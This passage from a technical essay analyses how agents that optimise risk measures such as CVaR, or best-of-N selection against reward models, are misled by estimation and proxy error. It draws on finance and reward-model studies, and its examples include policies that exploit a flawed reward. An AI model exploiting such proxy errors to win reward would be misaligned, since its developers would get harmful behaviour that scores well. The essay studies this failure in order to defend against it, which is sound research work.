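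This argument applies whatever the agent is estimating, so an agent that ranks policies by estimated CVaR will favor those whose lower tail looks better than it is. Regressional Goodhart has the same cause, with proxy error in place of estimation error. The curse weakens as the true values of the options move apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some simulated figures but kept this conclusion.

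CVaR estimates also tend to be slightly too high even before any selection among policies. The threshold formula takes a maximum over η, and an estimate uses whichever η gives the highest value in the sample, so the optimizer's curse affects even a single policy's estimate. For standard normal returns and α = 5%, the resulting bias is about 0.1 with 50 trials and 0.005 with 1,000.

### How much noisier the lower tail is

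The mean of n standard normal returns has a standard error of 1/√n. For CVaR, El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2018) prove in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* that the estimation error is approximately normal in large samples. For returns Z, its standard error is the standard deviation of the shortfall (η − Z)₊ divided by α√n, where η is the value at risk. For standard normal returns at α = 5%, η is −1.645 and the shortfall has a standard deviation of 0.123, so the standard error is about 2.47/√n.

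The table applies this to an agent that tries each of 100 identical policies 1,000 times and picks the one with the best estimate.

| Statistic | Standard error × √n | Average overestimate for the chosen policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| CVaR at 50% | 1.17 | 0.09 |
| CVaR at 10% | 1.93 | 0.15 |
| CVaR at 5% | 2.47 | 0.20 |
| CVaR at 1% | 4.59 | 0.36 |

Estimating CVaR at 5% as precisely as the mean takes about 6 times as many trials, or 21 times as many at 1%. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of policies. With 10,000 policies, it is about 0.12 for the mean and 0.3 for CVaR at 5%.

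For other distributions, CVaR can be estimated more precisely than the mean. The rare exploit in the six-policy example scores 5,000 in 1% of runs and 10 or −20 in the rest. After 1,000 trials, the standard error of its mean is about 16, because the estimate depends on how many trials scored 5,000. The standard error of its CVaR at 10% is less than 2, because those scores are not in the lowest 10%. An agent that ranks policies by CVaR is therefore less likely to choose one because of a lucky run of high scores.

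Rare disasters have the opposite effect. Suppose each of 100 policies has a 1 in 1,000 chance per run of a disaster that scores −2,000, and otherwise scores 10. The proxy gives the disaster an appropriately low score, so the only problem is that the agent may not see one. If each policy is tried 1,000 times, about 37 of the 100 will have no disaster, and both kinds of agent will choose among those.

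| | Estimate | True figure | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 7.99 | 2.01 |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | −30.2 | 40.2 |

The overestimate of CVaR is twenty times that of the mean, a factor of 1/α. If a safe policy that always scores 9 were also available, both the risk-averse agent and the risk-neutral agent would reject it. The risk-averse agent would lose 39.2 points of CVaR by doing so.

One remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as members of one population and pulls each estimate toward the population's average, pulling harder on noisier estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, traces the term to Smith and Winkler and mentions that they used this method, as did a similar paper published a year later. If the true CVaRs of a set of policies have a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent with 1,000 trials of each policy should keep 62% of each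 CVaR estimate's distance from the average. If the true means have the same spread, it should keep 91% of each mean estimate's distance.

When all the estimates are equally noisy, this correction doesn't change their order, so the agent picks the same policy but expects less from it. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others, because the correction lowers a favorable estimate more if it is based on few trials.

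### Errors that are the same in every run

More trials reduce the estimation error, but they leave the proxy error as it was. Whether proxy error affects a risk-averse agent more than a risk-neutral one depends on how the error varies between runs of the same policy. If a policy's score is too high by the same amount b every time, its proxy mean and proxy CVaR are both too high by exactly b:

CVaR_α(V + b) = CVaR_α(V) + b.

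If 100 policies have identical true returns and each has a constant error b, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the risk-neutral and risk-averse agents both choose the policy with the largest b. Both overestimate it by about 2.5 on average, however many trials they run. The reliable exploit, which scores 80 points too high in every run, has this kind of error. Risk aversion doesn't change the influence of such an error. The two agents may still disagree if some policies have more variable returns than others, but they would disagree in the same way if they used the true values.

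### Portfolios chosen from short records

Investors must often choose portfolios by an estimated lower tail with only a few years of data, and finance researchers have measured what happens when they do. In *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009) simulated investors who divide their money among five stock indexes to minimize the CVaR of their losses. They generated 50 artificial histories of normally distributed returns, using the average returns and covariances from 299 months of real data. Because they knew the distribution behind the histories, they could compare each investor's estimated risk with the true risk.

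With 50 months of data, the true CVaR of the chosen portfolios ranged from 465 to 723 basis points (hundredths of a percent) a month. Portfolios that Lim and colleagues picked at random also looked slightly safer than they were, but the estimates generally understated the risk of the optimized portfolios by more.

Investors who minimized variance instead did better, even when judged by true CVaR. For normal returns, the two methods would choose the same portfolio at a given expected return if the investor knew the distribution, so the whole difference comes from estimation error. In one comparison, the investors knew the true average returns and aimed for 40 basis points a month. True CVaR ranged from 613 to 691 for those who minimized variance and from 621 to 942 for those who minimized CVaR. The second group used the worst 1% of months, which is half a month in a 50-month record, so each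 estimate of CVaR depended entirely on the single worst month.

The underestimates were much larger in a market where, in 5% of months, a shock with power-law losses hit all five indexes at once. The true CVaR of the chosen portfolios ranged from 2,736 to 10,610 basis points, but the investors' estimates ranged from 1,053 to 4,957. Minimizing variance was only slightly better in this market, and the CVaR portfolios improved faster as the histories got longer. The paper was published in 2011 as *Conditional value-at-risk in portfolio optimization: Coherent but fragile*.

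El Karoui and colleagues found a similar spread with ten stocks and 250 days of simulated returns, so the worst 5% contained only 12.5 observations. Among portfolios with an expected return of 0.1% a day, the true CVaR ranged from 1.3% to 4%. They propose limiting the estimated variance of the CVaR estimate, which steers the investor away from portfolios whose lower tail is hard to measure. In their simulations, this brought the results closer to the true optimum on average.

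Estimation error also makes minimum-variance portfolios unstable. Ovalle, Laird and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios*, give an example with two assets whose volatilities are 0.99 and 1 and whose correlation is 0.99. An investor who re-estimates these figures each day from the last 63 days keeps switching between the assets, even though the true figures stay the same. Any optimizer can therefore be fragile, but in the simulations of Lim and colleagues CVaR stands out for how much data it wastes, because most observations contain little information about the tail.

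### Samples in which no portfolio is best

With some samples of returns, an investor cannot minimize CVaR. *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (Kondor and Varga-Haszonits, 2008) considers investors who may sell assets short, which means holding a negative amount of them. Suppose asset A returned 3% and 1% in two periods, while asset B returned 2% and 0.5%. An investor who holds 1 + a units of A and −a units of B would have earned 3% + a × 1% in the first period and 1% + a × 0.5% in the second. Both returns rise with a, so the portfolio looks safer the more B the investor sells short, and no portfolio has the lowest estimated CVaR.

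The same thing happens under every coherent risk measure whenever one portfolio does at least as well as another in every observed period and better in at least one. Buying the first and selling the second costs nothing and would never have lost money in the sample. The estimated risk of this combined position is therefore a negative number, −*r*, and coherence implies that adding *a* units of the position to any portfolio lowers the portfolio's estimated risk by at least *ar*.

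Kondor and Varga-Haszonits give an exact formula for the probability that no optimum exists when risk is measured by the single worst observation. The formula applies to normal returns and, more generally, to elliptical ones. With N assets and T observations, where T is at least N, this probability equals the chance of getting at most N − 2 heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

| Assets | Observations | Chance that no optimum exists |
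|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 20 | 32% |
| 50 | 100 | 42% |
| 100 | 150 | more than 99.9% |

These figures are lower bounds for every other coherent measure, including CVaR. In large portfolios, an investor who minimizes CVaR at 5% or 1% needs about two observations per asset for an optimum to exist, and many more for it to be accurate. Variance has a minimum once observations outnumber assets, but the estimate may be poor.

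Fitting a distribution to the data doesn't solve the problem. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor (2008), in *The instability of downside risk measures*, studied investors who correctly assume that returns are normally distributed and estimate only the averages and covariances. The instability was smaller but still present, and it also affected value at risk.

An agent choosing among policies cannot hold a negative amount of one, so its estimates will stay finite. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits argue that such limits on a portfolio only hide the instability. The investor puts as much as the rules allow into whichever asset happened to dominate in the sample, and a new sample may favor a different one. They consider this in one way worse, because an extreme but finite answer is easier to overlook than an infinite one.

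*Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall* (Kondor, 2014) attributes the problem to downside risk measures in general, which exist because investors supposedly needn't be worried about big wins. "Perhaps they should be", Kondor adds. Variance counts an unusually high return as a sign of risk, whereas CVaR treats it as a real gain or ignores it. This is a weakness for an agent with an imperfect proxy, because a suspiciously good score can be the only visible sign of an exploit.

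### When the model is slightly wrong

An agent with a fast simulator can run millions of trials and make its sampling error negligible, but the simulator may still be wrong. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, study which risk measures are robust to small errors in the model once an investor has optimized against them.

Their investor believes in a model M, while the true model is M*. A position g assigns a loss to each possible event, and the investor picks the g that minimizes a risk measure ρ under M. The gap between true and perceived risk is then

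ρ(g(M*)) − ρ(g(M)).

The measure is robust if the gap for at least one optimal position tends to zero as M* approaches M. The definition doesn't depend on whether some other position would have been better under M*. Embrechts and colleagues are concerned with bank regulation, where the danger is that a bank holds too little capital for the risks it has actually taken.

Value at risk fails this test. At the 99% level, it is the smallest loss that the investor exceeds with a probability of at most 1%, so the size of any larger loss has no effect on it. An investor who minimizes it therefore has a reason to move losses into the worst 1% of cases. If losses have no upper limit, no optimum exists, because the investor can always take larger losses in those cases to fund larger gains in the others. If losses have a maximum, under mild conditions the best position loses that maximum in exactly 1%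 of cases and a small fixed amount in the other 99%.

Even a slight underestimate of the probability of the large loss can make the value at risk of such a position far too low. Suppose the large loss is 100 and the small loss is 1. The value at risk is 1 if the large loss has a probability of 1%, but 100 if the probability is 1.01%. Expected shortfall at 97.5%, which is the CVaR of losses with α = 2.5%, rises only from 40.6 to 41.0. It already includes the large loss when the probability is 1%, so an investor minimizing it would have had good reason to avoid this position.

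Embrechts and colleagues prove that expected shortfall is robust in three settings:

- Positions have no limits, and no event's market price exceeds 1/α times its believed probability. The best position is then full insurance, with the same loss whatever happens.
- Losses can range from zero to the investor's original loss. Prices are constant or vary continuously with that loss, without flat stretches, and two models count as close only if they also agree about the size of extreme losses.
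- Losses can range from zero to a fixed maximum, with the same condition on prices. Any of the usual ways to measure the distance between models will do.

The requirement about extreme losses matters when a model misses a rare disaster. A model that leaves out a one in 10,000 chance of losing a million is almost right about probabilities, but the omission lowers its estimate of expected shortfall at 97.5% by about 4,000. Embrechts and colleagues warn that minimizing expected shortfall may be as problematic as minimizing value at risk without some guarantee that extreme losses are limited in this sense.

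*Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization* (Wang, 2021) illustrates the difference with losses that follow a Pareto distribution. The loss exceeds x with probability x^(−θ) for any x above 1, so a lower θ means a heavier tail. An investor believes that θ is 5 and can shed part of the loss, but must keep enough of it to satisfy E[x × g(x)] ≥ 1, where g(x) is the part kept when the total loss is x. Keeping a loss therefore counts more toward the requirement when x is large.

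To minimize value at risk at 99%, the investor keeps the whole loss when it exceeds 2.51, which the investor believes has a 1% probability, and limits it to 0.73 otherwise. To minimize expected shortfall at 97.5%, the investor accepts a loss of 0.80 in nearly every case and keeps the whole loss only when it exceeds 50, which the investor believes has a probability of about three in a billion. Wang plots the true risk of both positions for different true values of θ, and the formulas give these figures.

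| True θ | True value at risk (perceived: 0.73) | True expected shortfall (perceived: 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 4.99 | 2.52 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 4.64 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 2.39 |
| 1.5 | 21.5 | 17.7 |

Value at risk more than triples as soon as θ falls below 5, while expected shortfall hardly changes until the tail is much heavier than the investor thought. More data would not fix the problem with value at risk, because an estimate of θ is too high about half the time no matter how long the record is, and in all those cases the true value at risk is far higher than the investor believes.

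The last row shows the limits of robustness, since at θ = 1.5 the investor who minimized expected shortfall is also badly wrong. The true expected shortfall is infinite once θ reaches 1.

As a real example, Wang cites the Swiss bank UBS, whose risk systems treated top-rated securities as essentially riskless. UBS's investment in top-rated collateralized debt obligations, which bundle many loans together, grew more than tenfold between February 2006 and September 2007. But the case is weak evidence for preferring expected shortfall, because if a model gives a security no chance of a loss, its expected shortfall is as low as its value at risk.

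### How an optimum can be both robust and fragile

Lim and colleagues call CVaR fragile and Embrechts and colleagues call it robust, but the two claims are compatible. Embrechts and colleagues mean that the gap shrinks to zero as the error in the model does, but the gap can still be large with the amount of error that 50 months of data produce. El Karoui and colleagues likewise prove that the portfolio chosen from data approaches the true optimum as the amount of data grows, but they find that it is still far from the optimum with 250 days of data.

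The theorems also assume that the investor's options are fixed. When Kondor and Varga-Haszonits let the number of assets grow in proportion to the number of observations, the errors need not disappear. A developer who searches more policies as more data comes in may have the same problem.

The robustness results include a similar case with no optimum. When positions have no limits, expected shortfall has no minimum if some event's price is more than 1/α times its believed probability. The investor can then keep lowering expected shortfall by selling more insurance against that event, because the premiums exceed the apparent added risk. A short record can create the same illusion of unlimited improvement, since an event that never occurred in it has an estimated probability of zero.

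This is a good argument against using a quantile as an agent's objective, but a weaker one for trusting an estimated CVaR. CVaR at least gives the agent no incentive to shift its losses just beyond a cut-off, where the objective wouldn't count them. The estimate's accuracy still depends on the number of trials, the number of policies and how heavy the lower tail is.

### Wrong probabilities and wrong scores

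The factor 1/α keeps appearing because CVaR is the lowest average obtainable by reweighting the outcomes, with each probability multiplied by at most 1/α. Wang uses this dual form to place CVaR in a family of risk measures that differ in how they limit the reweighting. Replacing the cap on each probability with a penalty on the KL divergence from the estimated distribution gives another member, the entropic risk measure.

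The dual form of CVaR guarantees that a policy's true average score is at least its CVaR at 5%, provided no event is really more than twenty times as likely as the agent thinks. In the disaster example, an agent that correctly puts the disaster rate at one in a thousand gets a CVaR of −30.2, which equals the average score if disasters happened in 2% of runs.

The guarantee allows a moderate optimizer's curse. The best of the 100 identical normal policies has an estimated CVaR of about −1.87, which overstates its true CVaR but is still below its true mean of 0. The guarantee does not protect against an event missing from the sample, because CVaR multiplies an outcome's sampled frequency by at most twenty, and a missing event has a sampled frequency of zero. The 37 policies that had no disaster in 1,000 trials therefore keep their estimated CVaR of 10.

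Wrong scores fall outside the guarantee. How far they distort CVaR depends on two groups of runs, the lowest-scoring fraction α and the truly worst fraction α:

average X in the lowest-scoring runs ≤ CVaR_α(U) − CVaR_α(V) ≤ average X in the truly worst runs.

CVaR is the lowest average over any group that makes up a fraction α of the runs, so the proxy's CVaR is at most the average proxy score of the fraction α of runs with the lowest true scores. That average equals the true CVaR plus the average error in those runs, which proves the right-hand side. Exchanging U and V proves the left-hand side.

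In the six-policy example with α = 10%, the false-alarm policy reaches the lower bound. The average error in its lowest-scoring tenth of runs is −42, and its proxy CVaR is 42 points too low. The missed-catastrophe policy reaches the upper bound. The average error in its truly worst tenth is 104.5, and its proxy CVaR is 104.5 points too high. All its runs score 9, so changing their probabilities could not have lowered their average score.

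If the proxy is accurate in both groups, its CVaR is correct no matter how wrong the other scores are. The worst case also covers wrong scores only if the agent treats the scores as uncertain, which is the purpose of reward model ensembles.

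## What has been measured at each end of the reward scale

Most measurements of reward models concern high scores, because that is where optimization leads. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-N followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy and a and b are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. They chose this curve using runs with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with 60,000.

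These experiments selected only for high proxy scores. The reverse experiment would keep the answer with the lowest proxy score out of N and check whether its gold score is also low. This would show how far a risk-averse agent can trust low proxy scores, which it tries hardest to avoid.

### Why errors at high scores matter more in training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much damage proxy errors do at different points on the reward scale. The policy that maximizes average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(u/β), where u is the answer's proxy score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.2, the multiplier for the highest-scoring answers is e⁵, or about 148, times the multiplier for the lowest-scoring ones.

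To isolate the effect of errors, Zhang and colleagues let an answer's true value be the fraction of the base policy's answers that it beats, so true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy may shuffle these values among the answers but not change their overall distribution. Every such proxy leads to the same KL divergence, and the new policy's average true value is

∫₀¹ v(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

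where v(u) is the true value of the answer that scores u. This average is also the policy's win rate, its chance of beating a random answer from the base policy.

The paper compares a proxy that reverses the ranking of the best fraction c of answers with one that reverses the ranking of the worst fraction c. According to the formula, the loss from reversing the best answers is exp((1 − c)/β) times the loss from reversing the worst. The table gives the resulting win rates. The divergence is 0.65 nats at β = 0.2 and 2.9 nats at β = 0.02.

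| Share of answers in reverse order | Best reversed, β = 0.2 | Worst reversed, β = 0.2 | Best reversed, β = 0.02 | Worst reversed, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 80.7% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 80.3% | 80.7% | 91.9% | 98.0% |
| 50% | 63.2% | 79.2% | 52.0% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 28.9% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 97.4% |

When the proxy ranks the best half of answers in reverse order, optimizing harder lowers the win rate from 63.2% to 52.0%, much as the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When it reverses the worst 90% instead, hard optimization still gives a nearly perfect result, because the policy concentrates on the top 10%, which the proxy ranks correctly. But an error at the top does serious harm only if it covers a large fraction of the answers. If the best fraction c is reversed, the win rate approaches 1 − c as β approaches zero, so a proxy that reverses only the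 top tenth still leads to answers better than 90% of the base policy's.

The theorem shows that errors among high scores matter most, but not that errors about terrible outcomes are harmless. True value is a percentile, so a fatal mistake counts as only slightly worse than a poor answer. The weight exp(u/β) depends on the proxy score rather than the true value, so a catastrophic answer that the proxy scores highly is an error at the top of the scale. Reversing the order of the worst answers only swaps bad answers with one another and never gives any of them a high score.

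The exponential weights also belong to an agent that maximizes its average score. If the agent maximizes CVaR instead, with the same penalty on the whole policy's divergence, the threshold formula for CVaR gives each answer the weight

exp(−(η − u)₊/(αβ)).

For evenly spread scores, the threshold η is 1 − β(1 − α), or 0.81 when β is 0.2 and α is 5%. All scores above 0.81 get equal weight, while a score of 0.71 gets less than a ten-thousandth as much. Reversing the order of the best tenth of answers therefore leaves this agent's average true value at 0.90, while reversing the best half lowers it to 0.60. A risk-averse agent needs a proxy that keeps bad answers out of the top fifth, because a disaster that scores 0.85 gets as much weight as the best answer. The proxy doesn't need to distinguish excellent answers from very good ones.

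Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, similarly conclude that errors at low scores are usually harmless, based on how the policy changes during training. Policy-gradient training raises the average score in small steps, and answers that score below the policy's current average generally become less likely. A poor answer that deserves −0.5 but scores −0.9 would usually become less likely with either score.

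A false alarm, where the proxy scores an acceptable answer as bad, can even help training. In one of their simulations, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was initially much more common than the best one, training on the true rewards first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled there. When the proxy gave that answer −1, training moved directly to the best one. The agent can avoid the wrongly penalized answer without giving up a whole valuable policy, unlike in the six-policy example.

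Shang and colleagues tested whether this distinction helps to predict which reward model will work best. Their "harm-aware" accuracy ignores a ranking error if the policy's average score is higher than the score of every answer that should have lost. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true objective. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement on that objective better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Knowing which end of the scale the errors are on therefore explains only a small part of the outcome. Their theory also assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so it doesn't cover enormous gains or harms.

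### How well rubrics rank strong and weak answers

Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy at two levels of quality. Their proxies were rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. For a medical question, the criteria might include naming the right diagnosis and saying the condition is an emergency. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, a smaller model checked each answer against the rubric, and the answer's score was the weighted share of criteria it met.

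To improve a rubric, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two answers and asked for criteria that would distinguish them. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" set from 16 leading models. The researchers checked how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 1,000 prompts, using stronger pairs of answers from the finished chatbot Qwen3-8B and weaker pairs from its base version. The last column shows how often a model trained with each kind of rubric beat Qwen3-8B on health questions.

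| Rubric | Agreement on stronger pairs | Agreement on weaker pairs | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

The rows for a single pair are the best evidence that accuracy at the top matters. The good pair improved accuracy more on weak answers and the great pair more on strong ones, and training benefited mainly from the great pair. The last two rows support this less clearly, because the rubric with the best training result was slightly less accurate on strong answers than the one above it.

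Ties could explain much of the gap between 40.3% agreement on the strong pairs and 66.2% on the weak pairs, so the gap may not show that a proxy is worse at the top. Zhang and colleagues counted a tie as an error, but giving two answers the same score is less harmful than scoring the worse answer higher. Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so unless the rubrics did worse than guessing on the pairs they scored differently, at least 19% of the strong pairs must have been ties. If 39% of the strong pairs and none of the weak pairs were ties, the rubrics would have been equally accurate at both ends on the pairs they scored differently.

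One of their examples shows how such ties arise. Two answers correctly identified a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric also asked for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer had mentioned, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

Strong answers may also be closer together in quality, which makes them harder to rank even if the proxy's errors are no larger. The earlier noisy measurement, with standard deviations of 2 for true value and 1 for error, puts 85% of pairs in the right order. If strong answers vary only a quarter as much in true value, it puts 65% of pairs in the right order. GPT-4.1's own preference is also least reliable on close pairs.

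The weaker pairs contained typical answers from a base model, not its worst ones. The base model lost about 89% of its comparisons with Qwen3-8B on health questions, but an answer can lose without being dangerous. A rubric could reliably separate a thin answer from a slightly fuller one and still miss fatal advice. Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, a danger it failed to recognize could go uncounted.

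Examples of excellent answers may do little to help a rubric catch failures. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the changes to their health rubrics, they found that comparisons of merely good answers accounted for 56.5% of the added penalties and prohibitions. Comparisons of great answers accounted for more of the changes that raised standards of evidence or split a criterion into parts.

### Wrong answers at both ends of the scale

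Mathematics and programming problems offer a cleaner test because a program can check whether an answer is right. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026), best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. The average scores of the two groups mostly determine the outcome when N is small, but the spread of the scores matters more when N is large.

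Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers follow one with μ_w and σ_w. The highest of N scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log N) standard deviations. If wrong answers have a lower mean but a wider spread, their highest score starts out behind and catches up when

N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.3, the result is exp(1/0.18), or about 260. It is very sensitive to the spread gap. A spread gap of 0.2 raises it to about 270,000, and one of 0.5 lowers it to about 7.

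The formula gives the scale of N at which the change happens, but Yano and colleagues warn that it doesn't give the exact N with the highest accuracy. If half of all answers are correct and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, best-of-N accuracy peaks at about 71% with 10 to 20 candidates. It drops to about 64% with 260 candidates and falls below 50% only with several thousand. Normal curves have light tails, like the reward-model scores that Kwa and colleagues measured, so this decline doesn't require heavy-tailed error.

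The same assumptions have a different consequence at the bottom of the scale. The lowest score among N wrong answers is below the lowest among N correct ones by about

(μ_c − μ_w) + (σ_w − σ_c)√(2 log N).

At the low end, the lower mean and wider spread of wrong answers both pull their lowest scores down, so the gap between the two groups' lowest scores grows with N. In the example, the two groups' highest scores are equal at N = 260, while their lowest scores are 2 points apart. The next table shows the fraction of answers at each score that are correct, when correct answers score 1 on average and wrong ones score 0.

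| Score | Share correct |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.6% |
| −1 | 19% |
| 0 | 44% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 2.5 | 73% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 6 | 17% |

A very low score is therefore strong evidence that an answer is wrong, but a very high score is not good evidence that it is right. This pattern would favor risk aversion, because an agent that avoids its lowest-scoring answers will mostly avoid real mistakes, while seeking the highest scores may lead it to make them.

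Yano and colleagues tested the assumptions with six leading reward models and 10,000 answers to each problem. In 18 combinations of a reward model and a set of answers, wrong answers had a lower average score than correct ones in all 18 and a larger variance in 16. Wrong answers had both a lower average and a wider spread in about 71% of individual problems.

Best-of-N still improved accuracy on average. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192. It also rose with the other three reward models that had tabulated results. But on the subset of problems where selection eventually did harm, accuracy with the Skywork model fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. A developer who looked only at the overall average would miss this decline.

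The shape of the distributions may explain why the harm is not more widespread. In 12 of the 18 combinations, the scores of wrong answers stretched further below the typical score than above it. In those cases, much of the extra variance is at the bottom, where it makes low scores more informative without giving wrong answers an advantage at the top. Normal curves also often fit poorly. For three of the Skywork models, the scores of wrong answers passed a statistical test of normality on only 20% to 45% of the problems in one set. So the evidence for trusting low scores is somewhat stronger than the evidence that high scores mislead.

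### Rare answers with very high scores

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, examined the wrong answers that a reward model scored highest on a set of competition mathematics problems. For each problem, they counted how often the top-scoring wrong answer appeared among all the samples. It was usually rare, appearing fewer than five times. They explain that reward models learn from few examples of unusual answers and so score them less accurately.

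Chance could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers to a problem, six of them the same and the other 14 all different. If the reward model scored them at random, a unique answer would get the highest score 70% of the time. Showing that rarity itself makes scores unreliable would require comparing how often the top-scoring wrong answer is rare with the share of rare answers among all wrong ones.

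Another result from Li and colleagues also suggests that rarity is only part of the problem. One of their baselines is weighted best-of-N, which usually adds up the scores of all samples with the same final answer, so that a single lucky score counts for less. Across 12 combinations of language model, reward model and problem set, its accuracy ranged from 2 percentage points below ordinary best-of-N to 6 points above. They obtained larger improvements with a method that also steers new samples toward promising lines of reasoning and sometimes stops early.

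CVaR gives little weight to a high-scoring wrong answer that a policy produces once in a hundred tries. But best-of-N with a hundred candidates will often include that answer, and its high score makes it the one the user sees.

### Do human reviewers recognize weak work more easily?

Peer review of scientific papers shows a similar asymmetry. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence revisited the 2014 NeurIPS machine learning conference, whose program they had chaired. They found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations among accepted papers, but they did find one among rejected papers that they could trace to publication elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

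A difference like this can arise even if reviewers are equally accurate at all levels. Suppose scores and later impact are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, and the conference accepts the top quarter by score. The correlation would be about 0.27 among accepted papers and 0.39 among rejected ones, because the accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores. This would not explain a correlation of zero, but it makes the contrast less striking. Citations are also a rough measure of quality, and most rejected papers are ordinary work rather than catastrophically bad.

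### Severe failures with acceptable scores

Low scores can reliably indicate wrong answers without identifying most of them. In the example with means of 0 and 1, only 0.6% of answers that score −3 are correct, but 22% of all wrong answers score above 1, the average for correct answers. An agent that avoided every low-scoring answer could still give these wrong answers.

Yano and colleagues report averages and variances for the scores that real reward models give. If normal curves with those values were accurate, between 8% and 30% of wrong answers would score above the average correct answer, depending on the reward model and the set of answers. This estimate is rough because the curves often fit poorly. It also treats all wrong answers alike, although a slip in arithmetic is much less serious than a failure that injures someone.

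None of these studies measured how often a proxy gives a severe failure an acceptable score, or compared that rate with the proxy's errors on excellent outcomes. Their low groups consist of mediocre answers, wrong solutions to exercises and rejected papers. The studies support the view that ordinary bad outcomes are easier to recognize than excellent ones, but whether this extends to catastrophes remains untested.

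Measuring how often a proxy misses severe failures would require judging many answers if such failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a proxy misses fewer than 5% of them, a developer would need at least 59 severe failures, and the proxy would have to give all of them low scores. If one answer in 10,000 is a severe failure, finding 59 takes a random sample of about 590,000 answers, and someone must judge each answer without relying on the proxy. Researchers could instead write severe failures deliberately, but these may be easier to recognize than the ones an agent discovers while optimizing its score.

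## What happened when agents were trained to be cautious about an imperfect reward

An agent can be cautious about chance or about its reward. The first kind takes one reward as given and maximizes the CVaR of the scores that chance produces. The second kind, usually called pessimism, uses the lowest score that any of several candidate rewards gives, so unlike the first, it can lower the score of a reliable exploit.

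Two of the six policies from the earlier example show why. The reliable exploit always scores 30 but is worth −50, while the careful policy always scores 6 and is worth 6. Risk aversion over outcomes doesn't lower the exploit's score, because every run scores 30. If the agent has a second reward that also gives the careful policy 6, the agent's choice depends on how that reward scores the exploit, as the table shows.

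| Second reward's score for the exploit | Average of the two | Lower of the two | Choice by average | Choice by lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | Exploit | Exploit |
| 20 | 25 | 20 | Exploit | Exploit |
| −10 | 10 | −10 | Exploit | Careful |
| −50 | −10 | −50 | Careful | Careful |

An agent that uses the lower of the two scores avoids the exploit whenever the second reward scores it below 6. The second reward needn't be accurate. A score of −10 is low enough, even though it is 40 points too high. But if both rewards score the exploit above 6, the agent still chooses it.

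Pessimism also has a guarantee if, for every policy, at least one candidate reward doesn't overestimate that policy's value. A policy's lowest score is then never above its true value, so the chosen policy is worth at least its lowest score. The agent may still pass over a better policy because one candidate underestimates its value.

### Risk-averse training with a single reward

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied the first kind of caution to two older language models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). In one task, the model continues a movie review, and a sentiment classifier rewards it for being positive. In two others, it continues Wikipedia comments or web text, often abusive, and a toxicity classifier rewards it for staying civil.

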